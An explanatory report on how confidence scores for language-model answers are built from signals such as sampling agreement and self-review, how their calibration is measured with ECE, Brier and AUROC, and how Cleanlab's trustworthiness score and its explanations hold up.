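# Explainable confidence scores for AI outputs: combining signals and testing calibration

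## Confidence scores, their signals and how calibration is measured

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a system attaches to an output of a language model to estimate how likely that output is to be correct. People and software use these scores to decide which answers to accept and which to check. For example, if someone asks what year the Suez Canal opened, the system might answer "1869", show "confidence 0.90" beside it, and explain that nine of ten repeated answers agreed.

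Most readers will take a confidence score of 0.90 to mean that about nine in ten of the answers this system marks 0.90 are correct. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the score can't be a degree of rightness, and it may only be the share of answers that agree. People need the nine-in-ten reading to be accurate if they use the score to decide what to check, but the way the system computes the score doesn't guarantee that. Someone has to grade a batch of answers and count how many of those marked 0.90 are correct.

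Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and observed rates of correctness, and developers of large models seldom publish figures on it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, reviewed the reports of major model releases after OpenAI's GPT-4 and found calibration metrics in none of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found the same for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who wants to rely on a score will therefore usually have to test its calibration themselves.

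### What goes into a score

A signal is a measurable input to a confidence score, and a composite score combines two or more signals. Signals differ in what they measure and how much access to the model they require.

Token probabilities come straight from the way a language model writes. It produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the L tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

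p(answer | question) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t_L | all earlier tokens)

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers small scores, so many methods take the L-th root of the product, where L is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 have a product of 0.68 and a cube root of 0.88. Both figures measure how likely the model is to produce those words, not how likely the answer is to be true. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "1869" and "It opened in 1869", also divide the probability between them. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) says raw token probabilities are often saturated and unreliable as confidence scores because training rewards the model for predicting the next token, not for judging a finished response.

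Consistency is the extent to which a model's repeated answers to the same question agree. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes it as the fraction of ten sampled answers that match the answer under evaluation. A fixed rule matches mathematical answers, and a second language model judges whether two factual answers mean the same thing. The method needs only the model's text, but it requires extra calls. The scores are also coarse, which limits where a threshold can be set. Ten samples allow at most eleven different scores, and three samples allow only four. A more serious problem is that a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash repeated its error in all three extra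 answers for four of the nine questions it got wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of eight.

A system can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number or phrase, which is called verbalized confidence. In a typical prompt, printed in full in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question and its own response and has to give a number from 0 to 100. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether the proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score. An LLM judge is any language model asked to assess whether an answer is correct, including the model that wrote the answer.

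A model's stated confidence can change for reasons unrelated to whether its answer is correct. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for a score but kept the answers fixed, scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers twice, once as the model's own response and once as a user's suggestion. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own. There is also some doubt about what the stated number measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it was a substantially better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether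 the answer was right.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a language model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers the model computes between input and output, rather than on its text. Training one requires answers already marked right or wrong. Probes also require full access to the model's internals, so outside users of closed models can't use them. Finally, a system can check an answer against outside evidence, for instance by searching the web and comparing the results. That signal depends less on what the model learned in training and more on whether the search finds the right page.

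### Calibration and its measures

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value s,

P(correct | score = s) = s

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the source of much of the current vocabulary, illustrates calibration with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, not of any single answer. Even with perfect calibration, three in ten answers scored 0.7 are wrong.

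One example illustrates all the measures. A system answered 100 questions. It gave 50 answers a score of 0.9, and 40 of those were right. It gave the other 50 a score of 0.6, and 30 of those were right. Its overall accuracy is 70%.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence score for each group of answers. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The low group here lies on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6), while the high group lies below it at (0.9, 0.8). Real models can fall further below the diagonal. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering by AI agents. Under one condition, 123 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell in the top confidence bracket, with a mean stated confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 83%. Almost all of its answers were in that bracket, so its diagram amounts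 to a single point well below the diagonal. Guo and colleagues caution that the plot does not show how many answers each point represents, so a histogram often accompanies it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by group size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − mean scoreₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N the total. In the example this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05.

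Continuous scores have no natural groups, so the analyst must sort them into bins, and the result depends on the bins. If 35 of the answers at 0.6 in the example had been right, the high group would be 0.1 too confident and the low group 0.1 not confident enough, so two bins would give an ECE of 0.10. A single bin for all 100 answers would give an ECE of zero, because the mean score and the accuracy would both be 0.75. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, uses ten bins of equal width and adds a smoothed version of ECE that has no bin boundaries. It also reports the signed gap, which is the mean score minus accuracy. In the original example, that gap is 0.75 − 0.70 = +0.05. The plus sign indicates overconfidence, which ECE does not distinguish from underconfidence. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out in the signed gap.

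The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

with yᵢ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The example contains 40 errors of 0.1, ten of 0.9, 30 of 0.4 and 20 of 0.6. Squared and summed they come to 0.4 + 8.1 + 4.8 + 7.2 = 20.5, and dividing by 100 gives 0.205. Brier's measure is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting the true probabilities.

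On its own, 0.205 is hard to interpret, since it mixes several things. Statisticians separate them in two steps, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out. The squared error within a group is the squared distance between the group's score and its accuracy, plus the scatter of individual outcomes around that accuracy. The average scatter within groups, in turn, equals the scatter of all outcomes taken together minus the spread between the groups' accuracies. Putting the steps together, with wₖ for each group's share of the answers and ā for overall accuracy:

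Brier = Σₖ wₖ (sₖ − accuracyₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ (accuracyₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is an unfortunate name, because a high value is bad: it measures miscalibration. Resolution rewards a score for sorting answers into groups with different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. For the 100 answers:

- reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.005
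- resolution is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.010
- uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210

and 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205, as before. The identity is exact when all answers in a group share one score, and approximate when a bin holds a range of them.

The decomposition gives a minimum standard, which is to beat the Brier score obtained by assigning every answer the overall accuracy, 0.70. That score equals the uncertainty term, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. In the example, resolution exceeds reliability by 0.005.

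A model's predictions of its own success can also be badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then state a probability of success for each. The mean stated probability was 0.617, but the observed success rate was 0.103, with an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351. Uncertainty at that success rate is 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.092, so a forecast of 10% for every conjecture would have produced a far better Brier score. The result is harsher than a test on ordinary questions would be, because selecting problems the model considers promising tends to favor those whose chances it overestimates.

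A lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration. The official guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, *Probability calibration*, warns that the lower score may instead come from a model that is worse calibrated but discriminates much better. Comparing calibration between models is also difficult because uncertainty changes with accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* reports that model rankings can reverse once the comparison controls for accuracy.

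AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 70 correct and 30 incorrect answers, which make 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 800 pairs (40 × 20), and the scores tie in another 1,000 (40 × 10 plus 30 × 20). AUROC is therefore (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.6 to 0.01 would leave it at 0.62 but make calibration much worse.

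AUROC allows a rough comparison of the signals. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, using two models that are now old. Meyer and colleagues drew their 99 questions from the same dataset and used newer models.

| Signal | LLaMA-3 8B (Kang) | GPT-4o-mini (Kang) | DeepSeek Flash (Meyer) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Meyer) |
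|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, weighted by importance to the answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Consistency | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| Web-search check | 0.67 | 0.78 | – | – |

The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. Kang and colleagues use a more elaborate measure of consistency than the share of matching answers. Meyer and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they had the models report P(True) as a number. Those models' columns also rest on nine and eight wrong answers, so small differences between them are not meaningful. Still, the gap between stated confidence and three-sample agreement is wide in both newer models, and a plain average of the two signals brought no statistically reliable gain.

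A confidence score can discriminate well between right and wrong answers and still be poorly calibrated. In the same experiment, DeepSeek Flash's P(True) ranked answers well, at 0.92, but averaged 0.78 when 91% of the answers were right. Calibration depends heavily on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. In 2026 experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions in a chat format, reading confidence from the probabilities of the options in a multiple-choice test. Tuning and chat format together raised accuracy by about five points and ECE by about 16. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) had found verbalized confidence better calibrated than token probabilities for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which suggested it as a remedy. In the 2026 experiments, however, tuned models were worse calibrated than base models on verbalized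 confidence too, although the models had to rate every option in turn, including the three wrong ones, which is a harder test than rating only the answer they chose.

### Converting raw scores into calibrated ones

When graded answers show a gap between confidence and accuracy, a developer can adjust the model's scores without changing the model. This method, called post-hoc calibration, fits a function to the scores from one set of graded answers and applies it to the scores of new answers. The fitting set and the test set must not overlap, or the test will overstate the improvement.

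Two of the standard methods work on the logit of a score, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, and a score of 0.6 has a logit of 0.41. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns logits back into scores.

Temperature scaling replaces s with σ(z / T), where T is a single number called the temperature. Values above 1 pull all scores towards 0.5. The developer picks the T that minimizes log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For the 100 answers, the best T is about 1.54, which turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.57. The overconfident group is now much better calibrated, but a single parameter cannot lower its scores without also changing those of the group that was already well calibrated.

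Platt scaling has two parameters, a and b, and replaces s with σ(az + b). With a = 0.55 and b = 0.18, it maps the scores to 0.80 and 0.60, which are the observed accuracies.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It fits a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises, choosing the one with the smallest squared error. When a higher score has a lower accuracy than the score next to it, the method merges the two. If answers scored 0.95 were right 70% of the time and an equal number scored 0.90 were right 80% of the time, both groups would receive 0.75. In the report's example, there is nothing to merge and the result matches Platt scaling.

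| Scores for the 100 answers | High group | Low group | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.201 | 0.62 |
| After Platt scaling or isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 for every answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

AUROC is the same in the first three rows of the table because a strictly increasing function never reorders scores or creates ties, so every comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer comes out as before. Temperature scaling of a single score is strictly increasing for any positive T, and Platt scaling is for any positive a. A reviewer who checks the 50 lowest-scoring answers will therefore check the same 50 after either kind of recalibration. The displayed number does change, and so does the meaning of a fixed threshold such as 0.8.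 Isotonic regression can create ties where it merges groups, and ranking measures may shift as a result, according to the scikit-learn documentation. The scores in the last row have a perfect ECE but cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so a low ECE can carry little information.

These methods predate chatbots, and the best-known results are for image classifiers. Guo and colleagues recalibrated a 110-layer network that sorted small images into 100 categories. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. A more flexible method, whose parameter count grows with the square of the number of categories, raised ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the graded examples. The less graded data there is, the less flexible the recalibration function should be. Scikit-learn's rule of thumb is that isotonic regression performs as well as or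 better than Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 examples.

Recalibration can also do damage that calibration measures don't detect. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) reexamined a published claim that one form of histogram binning, which replaces every score in a bin with that bin's observed accuracy, gave the best calibration of image classifiers. The method did reduce calibration error, for example from 0.063 to 0.009 hundredths of a Brier point on a ten-category dataset. But it also erased the differences between scores within a bin. On that dataset, the Brier score more than doubled, from 0.78 to 1.83 hundredths of a point, and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. Isotonic regression lost only a little discrimination, and joining its steps with sloping lines, which removes most of the ties, lost none. On this evidence, developers who report ECE before and after recalibration should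 also report the Brier score and AUROC.

### Three questions about an explained score

So far the explanation in the opening example, "nine of ten repeated answers agreed", has played no part. Adding it to the number raises two questions that no calibration test can settle. One is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the score. Another is whether its content is true of the answer or of the evidence. Calibration remains a question about the number alone. Any of the three can fail while the other two hold:

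- Unfaithful explanation: nine of ten answers did agree, and answers at 0.90 are right 90% of the time, but the system computed the score from token probabilities and never used the agreement.
- False content: the system lowered a well-calibrated score to 0.90 because an LLM judge reported that historians dispute the year, and the explanation records this accurately, but historians do not dispute it.
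- Miscalibrated number: nine of ten answers agreed, the score is exactly that share and the explanation reports it, but only 70% of answers at 0.90 are right.

Each failure requires a different test. If a published formula produces the score, anyone with the inputs can check faithfulness by recomputing it. If a language model writes both the score and the reason, an experimenter has to alter the supposed reason and see whether the score changes. Checking the content requires verifying the facts it mentions, and checking calibration requires grading many answers.

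There is some evidence that these properties do not always occur together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) collected answers, explanations and confidence ratings of high, medium or low from 18 models, and measured faithfulness by how much an explanation helped another model predict the first one's behavior. The ratings predicted how faithful the explanations were, but not whether the answers were correct. The link with faithfulness was consistent among the leading proprietary models, with no clear trend among smaller open-weight ones. The explanations gave reasons for answers, not for confidence scores, so the finding applies to explanations of scores only by analogy. Still, it means that a model can give a high confidence rating and a faithful explanation for a wrong answer.

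## How Cleanlab's trustworthiness score combines agreement and self-review

Cleanlab, a software company, offers the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), a tool that gives a language model's answers a "trustworthiness score" from 0 to 1 and can add an explanation. TLM grew out of BSDetector, a method published in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023). BSDetector is designed for models that outsiders can only send text to and receive text from, and it needs no token probabilities, hidden states or graded answers. It combines the consistency of the model's answers with the model's review of its own answer. The formula is public, so anyone can trace how each signal changes the score.

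### How BSDetector computes a score

The model first generates the answer the user sees at a sampling temperature of 0, which makes it pick the most probable token at every step. The system then asks the same question five more times at temperature 1, which makes token choice more random, and tells the model to write a step-by-step explanation before each answer. This instruction makes the five samples more varied.

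Next, the system compares each sample with the original answer. It uses a natural language inference model, a small classifier that takes two statements and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The similarity s is 1 minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders of the two statements. Chen and Mueller chose contradiction because general measures of similarity also change with harmless differences in wording. As a result, a sample too vague to conflict with the original answer counts almost as much as one that confirms it.

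Inference models can be unreliable on single words, so the system adds a second comparison, r, which is 1 if the two answers match exactly and 0 if they don't. Each sample then receives

o = 0.8s + 0.2r

and the average over the five samples is the consistency signal, O.

For the self-review, the model sees the question with its proposed answer and chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure". A second prompt asks whether it is really sure and makes it choose again. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and the average of the two is S. Chen and Mueller used these fixed options because models that had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 nearly always gave numbers above 90. The final score is

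C = 0.7O + 0.3S

Suppose the model answers "1869" to the question about the Suez Canal. Four of the five samples agree, each with s = 0.95 and r = 1, and the fifth is 1859, with s = 0.1 and r = 0.

- Each agreeing sample receives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96.
- The contradicting sample receives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.
- The average is O = (4 × 0.96 + 0.08) / 5 = 0.784.

If the model chooses "correct" and then "not sure", the self-review score S is 0.75 and the overall score C is 0.549 + 0.225, or about 0.77. A display that attributed 0.549 to agreement and 0.225 to self-review would explain the score faithfully, because the score is the sum of those two terms.

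If the model instead rejects its answer twice, S is 0 and C falls to about 0.55. With a weight of 0.5 on each signal, C would fall to 0.39, so a system that accepts everything above 0.5 would accept the answer under the first weighting and reject it under the second. The weight matters most when agreement and self-review conflict. With S at 0.75, close to the agreement score, both weightings give about 0.77. Chen and Mueller fixed the weight on agreement at 0.7 for all their experiments without using graded answers to choose it, whereas some later systems tune their weights on graded answers. They recommend a larger value the more one trusts the model's self-review, but in their formula a larger value gives self-review less influence.

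The formula also limits the score in ways unrelated to correctness. Two paragraph-length answers almost never match word for word, so r is 0 for nearly every sample of a long answer. O then cannot exceed 0.8 and C cannot exceed 0.86, even if no sample contradicts the answer and the model approves it twice. With a threshold of 0.9, every such answer would go to a human reviewer. Self-review can move the score by at most 0.3. If all five samples agree as closely as the four in the example, C is at least 0.67, no matter how firmly the model rejects the answer on review.

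### What the tests of BSDetector measured

Chen and Mueller tested the method on two OpenAI models, both long superseded. These AUROC values are for the newer one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school math problems, and CSQA contains multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Plain sampling measures consistency without the step-by-step instruction or the exact-match term.

| Dataset | Plain sampling | Self-review alone | BSDetector |
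|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

The composite score separated right answers from wrong ones better than either simpler score on all four datasets. Much of the gain came from the step-by-step instruction. Without it, BSDetector's AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.837 on GSM8K and from 0.769 to 0.665 on CSQA. The original answers were generated without that instruction, and only 47% of those on GSM8K were right. Comparing them with five step-by-step answers therefore probably worked partly by checking them against a more accurate method.

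Other design choices had less consistent effects. Using ten samples instead of five raised AUROC to 0.802 on CSQA but changed it by no more than 0.01 on the other datasets. A crude measure of word overlap scored higher than the full similarity formula on CSQA (0.857 versus 0.769) but much lower on TriviaQA (0.650 versus 0.817). Inference models do poorly on the kind of short answers found in CSQA, but the formula still gave the inference model a fixed weight of 0.8.

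Chen and Mueller also used the score to choose among five candidate answers to each question. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47% to 69%, with ten times as much computation, while accuracy on CSQA rose by only half a percentage point. The scores can be used to choose the best candidate without being calibrated, as long as they rank the candidates correctly.

Chen and Mueller's main experiment can't show whether answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, because the one measure they report for it, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. The section is nonetheless titled "Calibration of uncertainty estimates", and they conclude from the experiment that the scores align well with accuracy.

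A later independent comparison, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 methods on five models and also measured calibration, reporting ECE and Brier scores alongside AUROC. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The datasets were TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each cell below gives BSDetector's AUROC, then its ECE.

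| Model and setting | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 0.58 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, direct answer | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct answer | 0.76 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.44 | 0.76 / 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.06 | 0.45 / 0.49 |

The same formula produced a well-calibrated score in one setting and a badly calibrated one in another. On GSM8K, letting Qwen3-4B reason first cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.06. Without reasoning, the model solved very few of the problems, so the AUROC of 0.37 rests on a small number of correct answers. A low ECE did not guarantee good discrimination. When the models answered TriviaQA directly, BSDetector's ECE was much lower for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen3-4B (0.12 against 0.46), but its scores for the Llama model barely distinguished right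 answers from wrong ones.

The method did poorly on code. For DeepSeek-V3 on HumanEval, its AUROC was 0.45, which is no different from guessing given a margin of about 0.05, and its ECE was 0.50. This is probably because inference models learn from pairs of sentences, not programs, and two correct programs rarely match character for character.

Ou and colleagues ranked 16 methods on direct answers by averaging seven measures over the four smaller models. BSDetector placed in the third tier, while two other methods based on sampled answers, Deg and EigV, came first. BSDetector did better when models reasoned before answering, with the highest AUROC of any method on GSM8K for both Qwen3 models. These results show that the score's calibration on one task may not hold on another. They can't be used to predict its calibration on a current frontier model, because all five models tested are small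 or well behind today's best.

### The product's claim to better calibration

TLM uses more signals than BSDetector. In *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model*, the article that introduced the product, Athalye, Mueller and colleagues (2024) describe how it reviews candidate answers, measures how far they agree in meaning and computes "probabilistic measures". They say its scores were "better-calibrated" in benchmarks than existing ways of detecting errors.

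The article's main results don't support that claim in the usual sense of calibration, because they cover only the accuracy of TLM's answers, AUROC, and the error rate among the answers with the highest scores. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the underlying model, TLM's AUROC was 0.812 on TriviaQA, against 0.704 for token probabilities and 0.623 for asking the model to rate its own answer. On GSM8K it reached 0.994. The error rates matter more to a team that can check only some answers. On SVAMP, the team could bring errors close to zero by inspecting about 20% of answers, compared with nearly 40% using token probabilities and 90% using self-ratings.

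These advantages are substantial, although they come from the company's own benchmarks. Both AUROC and the share of errors among the top-scoring 80% of answers depend only on the order of the scores. Athalye and colleagues' main results include no ECE or reliability diagram, so they are evidence that TLM ranked answers better than the alternatives but don't show whether its scores matched observed accuracy.

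Cleanlab's instructions to users also treat the score mainly as a ranking. The *Advanced Usage* guide warns against comparing the size of scores across TLM's quality settings, which trade accuracy for speed, and says only the rankings remain comparable. This warning would be unnecessary if 0.8 meant an 80% chance of being correct under every setting. The *Quickstart* guide similarly advises users to choose a separate threshold for each application.

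Configuration can change which signals go into the score. According to Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM*, the tool uses token probabilities when it generates the answer itself but not when it scores an answer from elsewhere. Users can replace the similarity measure or set the number of consistency samples to zero. Scores also vary between runs because they come from several calls to a model whose output is partly random. Stored results can hide this variation for up to 30 days. The same page describes scores below 0.7 as typically low and scores above 0.9 as high, depending on the use.

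It would be a mistake to read the most extreme scores as probabilities. In the *Quickstart* examples, the answer that Paris is the capital of France scores exactly 1.0, and the answer that January is the first month of the year scores 0.992. An altered answer naming February scores 0.00000003. If that last score were calibrated, about one in 30 million such answers would be right, which no practical test could confirm.

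Cleanlab offers an optional module, TLMCalibrated, for users who need scores that match their own standards. The user supplies TLM scores for a set of answers and a numeric rating of each one. The module fits a model to these pairs, then returns a "calibrated score" for new answers alongside the original. This is a form of post-hoc calibration, and offering it implies that the raw score isn't guaranteed to match any particular user's data, though it doesn't prove that the raw score is badly calibrated everywhere.

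The user has to grade answers before the score can be calibrated, and the meaning of the calibrated score depends on those ratings. If they are 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the score can estimate the chance that an answer is correct. If they measure how helpful or well written the answers were, the score estimates that instead, and a value of 0.8 does not directly show how often such answers are right.

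### Where TLM's explanations come from

Cleanlab illustrates TLM's explanations with an easily misread question, "What's the third month of the year alphabetically?" GPT-4.1 mini answered "March". TLM scored the answer 0.459 and gave the explanation "Found alternate plausible response: December".

December is the correct answer, since it comes after April and August in the alphabet. The explanation was useful here because it gave the user a specific alternative to check, but it presented December only as plausible and didn't account for the size of the score. In a companion example, TLM gave the answer "August" to the same question a score of 0.030, with an identical explanation. Something other than the existence of an alternative must have made one score 15 times the other, and the user can't tell what it was.

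The *Advanced Usage* guide lists four kinds of reason for a low score: an alternative answer, errors that the model found while reviewing the answer, a request that is unclear or needs knowledge the model is unsure of, and a prompt or answer unlike the model's training data. For high scores, the *Quickstart* examples show a standard message, "Did not find a reason to doubt trustworthiness." This message doesn't show how many samples agreed or whether anyone checked the answer against an outside source.

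Longer explanations include the model's reasoning, which can be wrong. In one example from Cleanlab, a user asks for the ISBN, the standard identification number, of R. F. Kuang's book *Katabasis*. TLM scores the model's answer 0.407. The explanation describes *Katabasis* as apparently not a known book by Kuang and possibly fictional, but Kuang published a novel with that title in 2025. The explanation also mentions a book database as a way to check, but the model relies on its own knowledge instead. The low score may still have been appropriate, since models often invent ISBNs, but a user who believed the explanation would wrongly doubt that the book exists.

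The same explanation may not faithfully reflect how the score was produced. It ends with a recommended score of "very low, close to zero", yet the actual score was 0.407. The gap could arise because self-review is only one of several signals, but then the explanation covers only one input to the composite score and omits whatever raised the result to 0.407.

Some explanations may not record how the score was produced. Certain configurations cannot save reasons during scoring, so Cleanlab lets users request an explanation afterwards, and it suggests the same to users who find the saved explanations too generic. A reason written after scoring cannot have produced the score, although it may describe the same weakness in the answer. To check whether an explanation is faithful, a tester would need to compare it with the signals recorded during scoring. That may now be easier because Cleanlab's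 *Core functionality for TLM* is a downloadable software package, so outsiders can in principle trace a score through the code.

Cleanlab's guide tells users that an explanation that makes no sense is strong evidence against trusting the model on that question. This makes some sense, since a model that can't discuss a question coherently may not have answered it well either. But the guide presents no data on how often answers with odd explanations are wrong. The argument also makes a low score hard to challenge, because sensible and nonsensical explanations both count as support for it.

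### When agreement misleads

Both of BSDetector's signals come from the model that wrote the answer, so a mistake the model makes every time can pass both checks. Chen and Mueller acknowledge that a model may repeat the same nonsensical answer, which the consistency check will not flag. They included self-review partly to catch such cases.

How often self-review succeeds depends on the task. In their tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, self-review alone reached an AUROC of 0.831 on GSM8K, where the model could redo the arithmetic, but only 0.506 on CSQA, which is about as good as guessing. Even a successful review can leave the score high. If all five samples repeat a wrong date and self-review rejects it twice, the score is still about 0.67. The trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues showed that newer models still repeat their errors.

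Athalye and colleagues argue that TLM captures uncertainty that token probabilities and self-ratings miss, which arises when a request is unlike anything in the model's training data. Unfamiliar questions may well produce scattered answers, which sampling can detect. But if a misconception was common in the training data, the model will probably repeat it across samples, and the same training may lead it to approve the answer on review.

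Agreement can also be low among correct answers when a question has more than one. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions about headache drugs, each of which a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 samples. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model answers acetaminophen all 18 times, for a consistency of 0.9. When asked to name an over-the-counter headache drug, it answers acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, so acetaminophen's consistency is only 0.3 even though it is still correct.

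To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called MACE. It has 12,000 factual questions in six areas, such as awards, rivers and mathematics, divided equally among questions with one, two, four and six correct answers. Questions in the same area share templates and differ in details such as the range of years, which keeps their difficulty similar. The researchers tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on models from four families. These are the averages, in percent, for Llama-3.1-70B:

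| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 79.3 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 75.5 |

Consistency fell as the number of correct answers rose, even though the questions became easier to answer correctly. It was 3 points above accuracy on questions with one correct answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. Consistency can fall further for more capable models, because they can produce more of the valid answers and alternate between them. It fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but by less than 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

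The effect also weakens discrimination when a system handles a mixture of questions, because correct answers to open questions get lower scores than wrong answers to narrow ones. Consistency had an AUROC of 0.80 on questions with a single correct answer, but this dropped to 0.75 when Wang and colleagues mixed all four kinds of question. P(True), which is close to BSDetector's self-review, changed less with the number of correct answers but discriminated worse throughout, with its AUROC falling from 0.68 to 0.64.

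Adding self-review to consistency therefore reduces the problem without removing it. BSDetector was not among the 15 methods, but its weights can be applied to the averages in the table. A score made of 70% consistency and 30% P(True) would average 59.7 on questions with one correct answer, which is 12 points too high, and 47.8 on questions with six, which is 14 points too low. Whether the score was too high or too low would therefore depend on the kind of question. BSDetector might do somewhat better if its inference model classified "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" as not contradicting each other, though the exact-match term would still lower the score because the answers differ. Cleanlab warns in its FAQ that TLM's scores may be low for open-ended requests without a single correct answer.

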